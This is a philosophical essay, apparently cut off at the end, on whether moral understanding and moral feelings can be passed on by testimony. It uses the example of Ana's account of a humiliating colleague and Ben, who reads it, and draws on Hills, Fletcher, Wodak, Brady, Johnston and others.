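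Hills and Sliwa also disagree about luck. Hills imagines a class in which every history textbook but yours is full of mistakes. Yours says, correctly, that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and you conclude that he was evil. She thinks you understand why he was evil but don't know why, since you could so easily have had another book. Sliwa answers that "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Hills grants that it sounds odd but thinks it is merely unusual. That doesn't seem to explain the oddness, because, as Sliwa says, "The queen wears a hat made of pickles" is unusual too and doesn't sound odd in the same way.

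### Having been there

Sliwa's other objection, which matters more for Ana and Ben, is that Hills makes a person's general capacity for moral understanding too much a matter of reasoning. Sliwa takes this capacity to be the ability to know right from wrong by any means, including reasoning, perception, imagination, emotion and advice.

One of Sliwa's examples is Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. When asked to explain why she helps, she says only that it would be unkind not to. Julie would do badly if judged by Hills's list, but Sliwa thinks she clearly has moral understanding. She can even pass some of it on. When a friend asks how to handle a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, Julie asks questions that draw his attention to things he had missed.

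Another example is George Orwell, who watched an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell wrote that until then he had never realised "what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man". He hadn't reasoned his way to this. Sliwa thinks that the experience helped him understand why execution is wrong, and that Hills can't explain how.

Sliwa offers two explanations of her own. One is that experience contains more detail than any description could. A visitor to a prison, for example, sees the many large and small ways it dehumanises people. The other is that an act may be wrong partly because of what it is like for the victim, which a person may be unable to appreciate fully without having been through something similar. A woman who has been the target of sexist remarks can remember how it felt and imagine how it feels to others, so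 she may notice remarks that other people miss.

Sliwa emphasizes the word "fully". She allows that testimony and imagination can teach people a lot, and that some experiences make people numb or cynical and worse at noticing what others need.

The puddle may support Ben's side as much as Ana's. Orwell described it in a sentence, and most people who have learned anything from it learned it by reading him. The readiness to notice such a thing would have been harder to write down, since nobody could have told him beforehand to look out for a puddle.

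Hills's list of six abilities does not include the ability to notice, unprompted, that something in a situation is a reason. Each ability on the list starts from an explanation, reason or conclusion the person already has. Ben could do all six perfectly on paper and still sit through a meeting like Ana's without realising that anything was wrong.

### What the hearer already understands

How much Ben gets from the pages also depends on what he already understood. Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when the hearer contributes enough. He agrees with Hills that understanding involves seeing how reasons support a conclusion, but he denies that a hearer always leaves this work to the speaker.

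In Boyd's main example, Sarah knows that she shouldn't hit her sister because it would hurt her sister. She has never thought about her brother in this way, and she hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah can fit this into what she already understands, so she now understands why she shouldn't hit her brother. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative. It works only when the new claim is close to something the hearer has already grasped. What Sarah knows about hitting wouldn't help her understand why she shouldn't lie to her brother.

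Boyd maintains that Sarah's understanding still rests on her mother's word. He thinks that if she stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would give up the belief about her brother and lose the understanding with it. But this seems wrong if she really understands. She knows why causing pain is bad and has seen her brother cry, so she no longer needs her mother's word.

Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, count something as testimony only while the hearer's justification still rests on the speaker's authority. Once the hearer sees for herself how the reason supports the conclusion, she has learned from the speaker, but not by testimony. On this usage, Sarah's mother taught her something, and Boyd and Hills may agree about what happened and disagree only about whether to call it testimony.

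Jones and Schroeter think testimony can pass on reasons. A union member may know, on a colleague's word, that solidarity is a reason to strike now, without seeing why it outweighs the reasons against striking. Tobias Steinig had objected that anyone who gives reasons is arguing and not testifying. Jones and Schroeter reply that "this is a reason for that" is a claim like any other, so a hearer can accept it on trust, much as a patient accepts that a treatment is the best one for a particular cancer.

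They agree with Hills that this doesn't give the hearer understanding, and that virtue requires understanding. But they think a person can act for a reason she knows only second-hand, and that people often need to, because they have to make decisions together and nobody is a good judge of everything. They describe a dean on a committee hiring a philosopher. The philosophers tell him one candidate's work is the best, but he can't see it for himself, so he threatens to block the appointment. If he had trusted them, he could have supported the candidate because of the quality of the work.

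Ben is in a better position than the dean because he can follow most of Ana's reasons, and he could still act on the ones he can't follow. If a trainee tells him a secret, he can keep it from the colleague because the colleague exposes people, not merely because Ana told him to be careful.

### Whether understanding includes feeling

The abilities in Hills's definition are all intellectual, and none of them requires a person to feel anything. Laura Callahan's *Moral Testimony: A Re-Conceived Understanding Explanation* (2018) adds a requirement, which Waggoner quotes. A person must see how the reasons support the conclusion and also respond to that support in feeling or motivation. On this view, someone who could explain perfectly why it is wrong to torture an animal, but who didn't mind the animal's suffering or want to stop it, would not fully understand why it is wrong.

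Waggoner attributes a similar view to Nathan Howard. One reason to hold it is that understanding why slavery is wrong seems very different from understanding why magnets stick to a refrigerator. Hills treats the two as the same kind of state with different subject matter. By 2020, though, she was writing that moral emotions and moral understanding support each other and develop together. She could therefore expect an unfeeling learner to find moral understanding harder to acquire, but not necessarily impossible.

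Callahan thinks her view explains what is wrong with moral deference better than older accounts of understanding do. Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, replies that she hasn't shown this. They probably disagree less than it sounds, since Waggoner lists Slome among those who think that understanding partly consists of feeling or motivation. A person could accept that and still doubt that it explains what is wrong with deference.

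Callahan and Howard both rely on examples of people who can explain why an act is wrong but are unmoved by it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, draws a different lesson from another such example. A hedge fund manager is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. He knows this would be wrong, can explain why, and can say correctly whether it would still be wrong if the details were different. But he sees no reason to care whether he can justify himself to the patients, so he concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and he raises the price.

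Dishaw agrees that the manager lacks some moral understanding, but he doesn't think the missing part has to be a feeling or a motive. He compares this manager with a second one, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway because he can't resist the profit. Only the second manager's failure is purely motivational. The first manager fails to draw the conclusion "I shouldn't do it" from "this would be wrong".

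This comparison makes it harder to use such examples to argue that understanding requires feeling, because an unfeeling reader might still draw the conclusion the first manager missed. Hills's list doesn't include feeling, but someone who shares her general approach could add it.

### A test for Ben

Suppose Ana tests Ben with three new cases. In the first, the colleague tells a story at a party about a mistake that Ana herself often jokes about. In the second, a manager learns in confidence that a trainee is struggling, and tells the trainee's supervisor so that the trainee can get help. In the third, the colleague publicly congratulates a nervous speaker on finally getting her figures right.

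Ben might say that the first is probably harmless, because Ana has already made the story public, and that the second breaks a confidence for the trainee's sake, which may or may not excuse it. The third breaks no confidence, but it resembles what happened to Ana, because the colleague is using something the speaker fears to make her look foolish. If Ben can give and explain these answers, he has done most of what Hills asks without ever having been humiliated.

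Ben's success wouldn't show that a reader with no feelings could do the same. Ben has been embarrassed, and he may reach his answers by imagining himself in front of the room. But the abilities Hills describes don't require a person to reach an answer in any particular way. A reader who did it by comparing thousands of other people's accounts would also pass. Whether text-trained models can do this has to be tested by experiment.

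If Ben passed, Hills would say that he understands, and Callahan would want to know whether he cares. Up to this point they could simply be using the word "understanding" differently. If it means a set of inferential abilities, nothing so far shows that it requires feeling. If it includes affect, an unfeeling reader lacks it by definition, however well they answer, and no test of their answers could show otherwise. (Whether a feeling also shows a person what badness is, as Kauppinen thinks, is a further question that neither definition settles.)

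The dispute is more than verbal if people who have the feeling behave differently from people who have only the abilities. They might differ, for example, in what they notice. Ana's third case is easy on paper because the description picks out what matters. In a real meeting, the colleague would just say "finally" and people would smile. If Ana regularly noticed this and Ben didn't, although he could explain it perfectly once she pointed it out, that would support Sliwa's claim that experience adds something to moral understanding. It would not show whether the difference came from the feeling itself or only from Ana's practice at watching for such things.

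The two may also act differently when following the verdict could make them unpopular. Ben may agree that mocking the speaker is wrong, conclude that he shouldn't join in, and then laugh with everyone else because he is new and wants people to like him. If people who have been humiliated hold back in such situations and equally well-informed people who haven't been don't, the feeling may contribute something that the six abilities leave out.

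However, feeling more does not necessarily make people act better. Waggoner discusses Karen Stohr's example of an employer who knows she must dismiss several people to save her company. She feels the force of the reasons against the dismissals as well as the reasons for them, and this makes it harder for her to do what she rightly thinks she must. If understanding includes such feelings, someone who understands more may sometimes find it harder to act well. An unfeeling manager might find it easier to do the right thing, though perhaps they would do it less kindly.

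Another learner might feel nothing, yet notice the insult, conclude that joining in was wrong, and speak up to their own disadvantage. Callahan may not have to deny that this learner understands. In the passage Waggoner quotes, she asks that a person be moved to act or feel the importance of the reasons, and a learner who reliably speaks up seems to meet the first condition without the second.

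## Whether a moral feeling can be formed because someone says so

Ana might want Ben to agree with her and also to be angry with the colleague, or at least wary enough not to confide in him. Fletcher argues that people find it very hard to form moral feelings like these on someone's word alone, and that this is a large part of why moral deference seems odd.

### What lack of understanding doesn't explain

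Hills explained the oddness of moral deference by saying that people who defer don't understand why the act is wrong, and so can't do the right thing for the right reasons. Fletcher thinks this is true of some cases but incomplete. Pure moral deference is extremely rare, and if Hills's explanation were complete, this would presumably be because people want to understand morality and act with moral worth. It is hard to believe that so many people have that concern, even implicitly.

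Reports of moral deference also sound strange. If someone asks where the stadium is, "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a good answer. If they ask whether it is wrong to watch boxing, "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, or like a roundabout way of saying what Ruth thinks. If you insisted that this was your own view, they would suspect that you held it half-heartedly and would soon drop it. They would suspect this whatever you did next. Fletcher compares this to wishful thinking, which is a strange way to form a belief even if nobody acts on it.

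Fletcher finds the same oddness outside morality. "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" sounds wrong, though "'Soñoliento' means sleepy. Ruth told me" is fine. You can take your doctor's word for how to become healthier, but it would be odd to take her word that you would be better off giving up some athletic achievement for better health. Neither odd case involves moral worth. Fletcher suggests that judgements about beauty, about what is good for a person and about right and wrong are all closely connected with feeling, while judgements about Spanish vocabulary are not.

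### Why a bare verdict leaves people cold

Fletcher's central thesis is that it is at least difficult for people to form a moral sentiment based only on someone's bare verdict. He also considers the stronger thesis that this is impossible, but his argument needs only the weaker one.

Nobody can feel anger at will. If you would get tenure by resenting a stranger picked at random, you still couldn't do it. Fletcher thinks it helps very little if someone you trust adds that resentment would be appropriate. To explain why, he points to the two features of moral sentiments mentioned earlier and adds a third:

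- They respond to apparent features of their object, so someone who knew of nothing the colleague had done would have nothing to be angry about.
- They feel merited, so Ana will go on trusting her anger until something counts against it.
- They resist rational control. Anger often fades when you learn that the other person was defending himself, but guilt can persist long after you have decided that you did nothing wrong.

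Fletcher tests the thesis on two cases. In Isolated Moral Testimony, I ask about your weekend, you say that your cousin did something immoral, and then someone interrupts us. I believe you, but I know nothing about your cousin or what he did. I may be sure that I would resent it if I knew more, but I don't resent it yet, because I don't know of any features to respond to.

In the case Change of Mind, which Fletcher borrows from McGrath, you and I have the same non-moral information about the death penalty. After careful thought, I either consider it permissible or can't decide. I then judge it wrong solely because you say so. This time I know plenty about the features of the practice, but my feelings are hard to change because they already seem to me to fit those features, and you have told me nothing new about them. Fletcher compares this to finding a food disgusting and hearing from an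 expert critic that it is delicious. The critic's opinion is unlikely to make the disgust go away.

If Ana says "He did something awful to me" and her phone rings before she can say more, Ben has only isolated testimony. If he has watched the recording but can't decide whether what he saw was wrong, and Ana tells him only that it was, he is in the undecided version of Change of Mind. In both cases, Fletcher would expect Ben to believe her without getting angry.

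People do sometimes get angry on very little information. A father who hears only that the babysitter did something terrible may be furious before he hears more. Fletcher makes an exception for hearers who add to what they hear, so he could answer that the father has imagined the details. This seems right, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because people who are told so little usually imagine the rest.

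Testimony may also be better at weakening a feeling than at starting one. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that other people's moral testimony never makes it reasonable to form a moral judgement, but sometimes makes it reasonable to revise one. Fletcher allows that sentiments can change when people learn something about their origin, for instance that a bad mood made them misread a remark. If someone I trust disagrees with me, that is some evidence that my reaction is mistaken. So if Ben were already angry, being told "It wasn't as bad as it looked" might calm him, even though being told "It was wrong" couldn't have made him angry.

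### Three views of what Ben would be missing

How much Ben loses if the feeling doesn't reach him depends on what a moral judgement is.

Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are more like desires than like beliefs. Many philosophers have supposed that this would easily explain the trouble with deference, because if there is no moral knowledge, nobody can pass it on. But most non-cognitivists today say that there is moral knowledge, so Fletcher offers them another explanation. If judging an act wrong consists in having a certain sentiment towards it, and Ben can't get the sentiment from Ana's word, then he can't get the judgement that way either, though he can still say "It was wrong".

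On a hybrid theory, a moral judgement combines a belief with a sentiment. Ben can easily get the belief from Ana but not the sentiment, so he has only part of the judgement.

Fletcher's third view is a form of realism on which moral judgements are beliefs about which sentiments are fitting. To judge that the colleague acted wrongly is to believe, for example, that it is fitting to resent him. Whether it is fitting doesn't depend on what anyone feels. Ben can get this belief in full from Ana, and if she is reliable he may know that it is true, but he won't get the resentment. In Fletcher's example, if someone tells you only that a man called Colin is admirable, you may come to know that he is, but you won't admire him, because you don't know what he has done to deserve it.

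On this last view, only the belief transfers, so Ben thinks that resentment is called for but doesn't feel any. Fletcher describes this as at least a kind of discord and perhaps a form of irrationality. It is also a practical problem, because on his first Friday in the department Ben could know that the colleague deserves his distrust and still find him easy to talk to.

The choice between these views would matter even more for a learner who had no feelings at all. If the non-cognitivist is right, and moral judgements are sentiments, such a learner could not make a single one. If Fletcher's realist is right, the learner could believe every moral truth there is without ever having the feelings those beliefs are about. (Other realists deny that moral judgements have any such connection with sentiments. They can't use Fletcher's explanation, and he thinks they will have the most trouble accounting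 for the oddness of deference.)

### A hundred voices

Kant held a similar view about beauty. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), he wrote that if someone doesn't find a poem beautiful, even "a hundred voices, all praising it highly" won't make him approve of it inwardly. He may pretend to like it so that people won't think he lacks taste. Fletcher thinks Kant's reason is that an aesthetic judgement must rest on the judge's own pleasure in the object, which other people's praise can't supply.

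Later philosophers discuss this as the acquaintance principle, a name that comes from Richard Wollheim. According to this principle, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects and, with few exceptions, can't be passed from one person to another. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, quotes Wollheim's wording, which expressly contrasts aesthetic judgements with moral knowledge, so Wollheim, at least, did not think of morality as a parallel case.

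The principle is too strict as a claim about what people can know. In *My Delicate Taste*, Fileva points out that she can justifiably believe there are great poems in Chinese without having read any. She also describes a violin teacher, from a novel by Rebecca West, who thinks her pupil is a genius until a famous musician tells her otherwise. The teacher could reasonably believe him. Fileva adds that a person's beliefs and feelings can differ even when she isn't deferring to anyone. A reader may conclude that Virginia Woolf's novels are better than Joseph Conrad's, yet enjoy only Conrad's and blame her own taste.

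Fletcher keeps part of the acquaintance principle by making it about feeling. He asks why judging a painting should require experience of it, and how much experience would be enough. He answers both questions by saying that people need whatever contact with an object allows them to respond to it with feeling. Someone who has never seen the painting may know from a critic that it is beautiful, but will take no pleasure in it. Fletcher's answer also covers a case that the acquaintance principle does not, in which you stand in front of the painting, feel nothing, and hear from the critic that it is beautiful. It would still be odd to take the critic's word, even though you have seen the painting yourself.

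### Being led to a feeling

A person who takes a critic's word for a painting they have never seen has neither experienced the painting nor worked out for themselves what to think of it. These two failures are easy to confuse. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen separates the demand for acquaintance from the demand for autonomy by imagining one person who meets only the first and another who meets only the second.

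Brandon goes round museums with an audio guide. He looks at the paintings it tells him to look at, finds each detail it mentions, and accepts its judgement only when he can see the relevant quality for himself. He never looks for anything else, and he never forms an opinion without a guide. Kate thinks hard about every film she sees and has strong views of her own, but she also judges films she hasn't seen from the director's earlier work. Brandon has acquaintance without much autonomy, whereas Kate judges the unseen films autonomously but without acquaintance.

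Nguyen would trust Brandon's particular judgements more than Kate's about films she hasn't seen, but he thinks Kate has a much better aesthetic life. He compares appreciating art to playing a game. Players try to win, but they often play for the struggle rather than the victory. People likewise try to judge a painting correctly, but they mostly value the looking and thinking, so taking an expert's word is like looking up the answer to a puzzle. Nguyen doesn't claim that morality works the same way, and it would be surprising if it did, since Ben wants to know whether to trust the colleague and would gladly look up the answer.

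Brandon can presumably enjoy a painting because the guide has shown him where to look. If so, a person can depend heavily on someone else and still have a feeling of their own, so the obstacle to getting a feeling from testimony can't simply be a lack of independence.

According to Gorodeisky and Marcus's *Aesthetic Knowledge*, the basic kind of aesthetic knowledge is a feeling, appreciation, and aesthetic knowledge held merely as belief ultimately depends on it. On their account, a critic can't make readers appreciate a film by announcing that it is good, but can point out features that merit appreciation, so that readers appreciate the film because of those features. A viewer may leave a film troubled without knowing why and read several reviews before finding one that explains it. The reviewer has told the viewer something, but the viewer recognises that it is right by comparing it with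 their own experience.

Ana could do the same for Ben if they watched the recording together. She could stop it when the colleague imitates her and say, "Listen to how he does the voice." If Ben then felt angry, his anger would be a response to what the colleague did, even though he wouldn't have noticed it without her.

### Having a reason to feel

Wodak challenges the view that approving or disapproving on someone's bare word is defective. Suppose Kiara, whose taste you know to be reliable, tells you that Big Freedia's song "Azz Everywhere" is beautiful, and you approve of it without having heard it. Most philosophers would say that her word gives you only a weak reason to approve, or none.

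Wodak thinks they should have compared your case with one that differs only in what Kiara tells you, instead of with Kiara's own. She is better placed than you are because she has listened to the song on repeat, but that doesn't show what her testimony adds. Suppose she had told you only that "Azz Everywhere" is a song, not that it is a beautiful one. You would then have had less reason to approve of it, so her calling it beautiful must have given you some reason.

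The moral version works the same way. Wei, who is highly reliable, says they saw someone do something wrong, and you disapprove of the act. You would have less reason to disapprove if Wei had said only that they saw someone do something, or if the same report had come from someone less reliable. You would have more reason if an extremely reliable person had called the act monstrous. Wodak sees no grounds for thinking that such reasons must always be weak. People approve of songs they have heard once, while distracted, and nobody calls their approval unjustified. An expert's word could be at least as good a basis for approval.

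If Wodak is right, Fletcher and Enoch's explanation of why deference is odd is incomplete. They start from the puzzle that testimony gives people good reason to believe a moral claim, yet believing it for that reason seems odd. They answer that it is odd to hold the belief without the feeling, and odd to form the feeling on someone's word. But if testimony also gives good reason for the feeling, it is just as puzzling that forming the feeling on someone's word is odd.

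This is a good objection to the explanation, but it doesn't refute most of Fletcher's thesis. The thesis is mainly about what people are able to feel, while Wodak's argument is about what they have reason to feel. Someone can have excellent reason to be grateful to a tiresome uncle and still not feel grateful. Wodak's examples stipulate that you disapprove of the act, so they can't show that disapproving is easy. In a footnote, Fletcher concedes that reports about a feeling may sometimes cause people to have it, but denies that anyone can rationally form the feeling on that ground alone. Wodak's comparisons do count against this denial.

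Wodak and Fletcher also have different feelings in mind. Wodak chose approval because it is undemanding, a "warm, fuzzy feeling" that needn't be about anything specific. Fletcher writes about anger, guilt and resentment. Wodak doubts that these are so different, and gives the example of blaming nameless chief executives for their companies' policies. But someone who blames them knows what the policies are, while Fletcher's hearer doesn't know what the cousin did.

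Wodak also agrees that being told a joke was funny gives nobody a reason to laugh, and relies on intuition to show that disapproval is different. Resentment may be closer to laughter, since both respond to something in particular. If so, Ben could reasonably disapprove of the colleague on Ana's word alone, but would have to hear more before he could resent him.

Even a feeling that fits its object may have less moral worth if it came from deference. In *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes*, Max Lewis (2025) argues that feelings, like actions, can have moral worth, but only if the person is sensitive to whether their moral reasons for the feeling are good enough. People who take a moral claim fully on trust are disposed not to try to acquire that sensitivity. If Ben resented the colleague only because Ana said he should, his resentment might be fitting but still lack moral worth.

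### Whether missing feeling is what makes deference odd

Two further objections count against Fletcher's explanation of the oddness, but not against his claim that feelings are hard to acquire from a verdict. Fileva mentions people who find Peter Singer's moral arguments convincing but don't yet have the feelings to match. Others may think these people are mistaken, but don't think they reached their view improperly. Fletcher himself notices that someone may reason their way to the belief that eating meat is wrong and still be unable to blame anyone who eats it. This person has the same clash between belief and feeling as Eleanor, who took a friend's word about meat, but seems much less odd. Fileva concludes that the trouble with deference is that the hearer relies on someone else's feeling or understanding, not that the hearer lacks their own.

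Andreas Mogensen and Stephen Wright raise the other objection, which Hlobil summarises in *Why You Cannot Make People Better by Telling them What is Good*. If a guru shapes a follower's feelings as well as their beliefs, the two do not clash, yet deferring to the guru looks no better than ordinary deference, and perhaps worse.

These examples make it unlikely that missing feeling fully explains what is wrong with deference. But for Ana and Ben, it only matters whether a verdict can produce a feeling, and neither objection gives a reason to think that it usually can.

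### Why telling people what is good does not make them better

Even if Ana's word made Ben angry with the colleague, he would have one feeling about one event, and he might still feel nothing at the next meeting where someone revealed something told in confidence. Hlobil assumes that merely accepting true moral testimony doesn't make people more virtuous, and asks why. The answer isn't obvious, because someone who knew all the relevant moral facts from testimony and reliably acted on them might seem to lack nothing we could want.

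Hlobil argues that testimony can't give people the ability to draw an inference. If I tell you that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of set theory, you may come to know that it does, but you still won't be able to derive it. The same is true of practical reasoning. Suppose a strict utilitarian, who thinks that only happiness matters, has promised to mow my lawn. I tell him that his promise is a good enough reason to mow it, and he believes me. He can now reason that he promised, that his promise is a good enough reason to mow the lawn, and that he should therefore mow it. But he still can't go straight from the promise to the mowing, as most people do.

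Following Aristotle, Hlobil thinks of virtues as dispositions to choose well, which require the ability to reason from the right considerations to the right action. Accepting testimony doesn't provide that ability. Hlobil also doubts that it can provide dispositions to feel certain emotions or to notice what matters morally, but argues for this much more briefly. Testimony can still contribute to virtue over time. A child who keeps doing as she is told may form good habits, and may develop these abilities along with them.

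Hlobil presents this as a view that optimists can accept, because people can still gain moral knowledge by testimony and have a duty to act on it. Ben may be right to avoid the colleague because Ana told him to, but that won't make him someone who would have been wary without being told.

### More than a verdict

Ana's two pages contain much more than a verdict, so Fletcher's thesis doesn't apply to them. His own account of moral sentiments suggests that the pages should work better than her bare word. Ben learns from them about the confidence, the imitated voice and the laughter, which gives him features to respond to. If he gets angry, those features can seem to him to merit his anger. Although sentiments resist control, Fletcher says they typically change when people's beliefs about the object change, and Ben has gained many new beliefs about the colleague from the pages.

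Fletcher sometimes writes that a hearer needs "proper acquaintance" with an act before the feeling will come. If he meant acquaintance in Russell's sense, no description could be enough, and nobody would get angry about something they had read in a newspaper. But the example of Colin suggests a weaker requirement. You don't know what is admirable about Colin, so you don't admire him. If someone told you that he had spent ten years looking after his sick brother, you might well begin to admire him without having met him.

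Nguyen notes a similar distinction, which he credits to Madeleine Ransom, in the debate about art. A speaker gives bare testimony by saying that a painting is beautiful, and rich testimony by describing it in enough detail for the hearer to judge it from the description. The usual intuition against aesthetic testimony concerns only the bare kind. Ana's pages are rich testimony. Stories can make readers feel things, so whether her pages move Ben will probably depend on how well she writes.

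Gorodeisky and Marcus use an example to show how little contact with an event anger requires. Kaito is angry with his mother because she singed his toast. To be angry about that, he must be aware that the toast is singed, but he needn't have seen it. He might be just as angry if his sister had eaten the toast and told him it was singed.

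## What feeling might add to knowing that something is bad

Suppose Ben reads Ana's two pages and, unlike Kaito with his toast, feels nothing. He believes that the colleague wronged her, he can explain why, and he answers her three test cases correctly. Many philosophers would say that he still doesn't fully appreciate how bad it was. They could mean any of three things:

1. Emotions justify beliefs about value. Ana's anger gives her a reason to believe that the colleague wronged her, and Ben doesn't have that reason.
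2. Emotions supply the concepts. Someone who could never feel anger or humiliation wouldn't know what "offensive" or "humiliating" meant.
3. Emotions give people a grasp of value that knowledge lacks. Ben has the concepts and a well-founded true belief, but the badness isn't clear to him in the way it is to Ana.

These claims are easy to confuse because philosophers illustrate all of them by comparing feeling with seeing colours. But a person can hold one without the others. In *How Emotions Grasp Value*, for example, Kauppinen (2024) defends the claim about grasp but doubts that emotions justify beliefs.

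### Whether Ana's anger is evidence

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, which Tappolet defends, an emotion can make a person aware of a thing's value much as sight makes her aware of its colour. If you see a red apple on the table, you may believe it is there without an argument. Likewise, if Sam is afraid of an approaching dog with big teeth, his fear presents the dog as a threat, and he may believe that it is one unless he has reason to distrust his fear. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, call this view emotional dogmatism. An irascible man in weekly anger management classes has reason to distrust his anger, so it doesn't entitle him to believe that someone has insulted him.

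Michael Brady objects that people ask for reasons for an emotion but not for seeing something. If someone asks how you know about the apple, "I saw it" is normally enough. If someone asks Ana how she knows that the colleague's behaviour was offensive, "It made me angry" isn't enough, because they can still ask why it made her angry. She will then mention the confidence and the imitated voice. Brady thinks that facts like these are her evidence and that the anger adds nothing to them. A review of his book *Emotional Insight* gives the example of someone afraid of a lion. The evidence that the lion is dangerous is its claws and teeth, and the fear is only a temporary substitute for that evidence.

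Brady does think emotions are useful. On his view, as Deonna and Teroni explain it, emotions work like alarm bells. Someone who wakes up frightened by a noise checks whether there is any danger. Someone who feels ashamed at breakfast goes over what they said at last night's party. If the search succeeds, the person finds evidence they could describe to anybody.

Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, replies that people who call emotions mere stand-ins overlook the difference between the reasons that exist and the reasons a person possesses. The colleague's contempt was a reason to distrust him even if nobody in the room noticed it. Ana's anger may partly explain how she came to possess that reason.

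Even so, it is hard to see how the anger itself could justify Ana's belief. Deonna and Teroni point out that anger can justify a belief only if something justifies the anger. If Ana already had the impression that the colleague was being offensive, that impression could justify her belief without the anger. If she had noticed only his tone and the laughter, and this was enough to justify her anger, it is unclear why it would not also be enough to justify believing that he was offensive. Either way, the anger may lead her to the belief and to the evidence for it, but it seems to add no further evidence.

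It matters little to Ben whether Tappolet or Brady is right. If Tappolet is right, Ana has a kind of evidence that Ben lacks, but he can still learn from her, just as someone who wasn't in the kitchen can learn about the apple from someone who was. If Brady is right, Ben is even better off, because the pages contain the facts that justify Ana's belief.

The case would be harder if Ana had reacted to something she can't put into words. Deonna and Teroni note that fear can respond to cues that are difficult to articulate. Anger at a tone of voice may do the same. The pages would then leave out part of the evidence, and Ben would have to trust Ana's reaction because her reactions are usually right. He could still learn the verdict, as people learn from an experienced mechanic who says an engine sounds wrong.

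### Whether someone without the emotion could have the concept

Deonna and Teroni find a better case for emotion in what people mean by their value judgements. Neo-sentimentalists hold that to understand what it means to call ice dangerous is to understand that fear is an appropriate response to it. They explain calling a joke funny in the same way, with amusement in place of fear. On one version of this view, a person who can't feel anger is like someone born blind, who may grasp colour concepts indirectly but doesn't fully understand what she means by them.

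This is more plausible for some concepts than for others. Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, describes the common intuition that people who have never been amused don't really know what an amusing thing is, however much others have told them. That seems right, perhaps because it is hard to say what amusing things have in common except that they amuse people. But a dangerous thing is one that is likely to cause harm, and someone who had never been afraid could understand that. Kauppinen grants that people who are good at handling a threat may grasp that it is dangerous without fearing it. He suggests that fear is about the fearsome rather than the dangerous, and explains the fearsome as something the person can't manage.

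"Humiliating" is probably closer to "amusing", since humiliating treatment is roughly the kind that makes people feel humiliated. "Wrong" is harder to classify. Suppose Fletcher's realist is correct that to judge an act wrong is to believe that resentment fits it. Then anyone who makes the judgement needs a concept of resentment. They could try to learn it from a description, as the feeling people have towards someone who has wronged them, but this description uses the concept of wrongness, which they are trying to acquire. People who have felt resentment can avoid this circularity by thinking of the feeling itself. Someone who hasn't would have to observe what resentful people do.

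Deonna and Teroni also consider an argument about how people recognise offences. A concept is useful only if a person can apply it to new cases, but offences have little in common when described plainly. Stepping on someone's foot can be an offence, and so can reading their private emails, keeping them waiting for an hour at the doctor's, or ignoring them at work. According to the argument, these are all offences because they make people angry, so a person's own anger guides her when she meets a new case, where she would otherwise have only a list of known offences to go by.

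However, Deonna and Teroni's own account of anger suggests another way to sort the cases. In their example, Jane gets angry when a man steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had pushed her around or pried into her emails, but not if he had stepped on her foot by accident or apologised at once. Deonna and Teroni use this pattern to show that Jane is responding to offence and not merely to a sore foot. But the pattern is easy to put into words. A learner who never got angry could find out what angers and calms other people, and use this to judge new cases.

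The comparison with blindness is therefore misleading in one respect. A learner without anger can detect most of what makes a new act offensive, including whether the person meant it and whether they apologised, whereas a blind person can't detect anything that would tell her whether a new tomato is red.

Ben has been angry and embarrassed before. Even if value concepts depend on a capacity for emotion, he has that capacity, so he can understand every word Ana wrote without feeling anything as he reads.

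### The authority of affect

But having the word "humiliating" might not give Ben much of what Ana knows. In *The Authority of Affect* (2001), Johnston discusses values too specific to have names, such as the particular way one person is charming. He compares them to cherry red, which people need to see before they can judge much about what it is like. He says that someone who has never been moved by a thing is "aspect-blind" and sees the world as more neutral than it is.

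He begins with praise in letters of recommendation. After reading a great many of them, he noticed that formulaic praise is unconvincing because it lacks the details a real admirer would have seen. He thinks specific praise is a reliable sign that the writer admires the person. This seems right about most letters, though a writer who copied the details from someone else's letter would sound just as admiring.

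Affect has authority, in Johnston's sense, because it makes a desire or an action seem fitting to the person who has it, so she doesn't look for a justification. He contrasts it with a mere urge. If you kept wanting to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs felt, the urge might be strong enough to make you do it, but you would have no idea why you were doing it. Adding discomfort to the urge and relief to its satisfaction wouldn't give it authority, since people who compulsively wash their hands have both.

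Believing that an action is worthwhile cannot always take the place of affect, either. Johnston describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. Halfway through the term, his own words begin to sound to him like something overheard in a bus station. He still believes the course is good for his students, who are enjoying it, but he has to force himself to finish the lecture. According to Johnston, he has lost more than motivation, because what he is doing no longer makes immediate sense to him. Johnston admires people who do the right thing without any feeling for it, but only as he would admire an archer with no fingers who won a gold medal.

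Johnston's explanation is that affect reveals values that are really there. Projectivists think people project their feelings onto a world that contains no values. Johnston argues that they can't distinguish the urge to turn doorknobs from the revulsion that makes many target-shooters wince and miss the first time they aim at an animal. On the projectivist view, both are just psychological forces, one prompting action and the other inhibiting it.

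In *Sensing values?*, Wedgwood (2001) replies that Johnston hasn't ruled out that his rivals can explain the authority of affect equally well. Affect might also reveal values without being a way of sensing them. Vanello agrees with Johnston that affect discloses value but thinks his account fails because of what it borrows from a theory of visual perception.

Whoever is right about the metaphysics, Johnston has described a real difference between Ana and Ben. Keeping quiet near the colleague makes sense to Ana without any thought, while Ben, like the lecturer, may have to remind himself why he is doing it. But the lecturer presumably cared about his subject once. His case shows that a belief in something's value can outlast the feeling, but not whether someone who never had the feeling could acquire the belief.

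### Partial and full grasp

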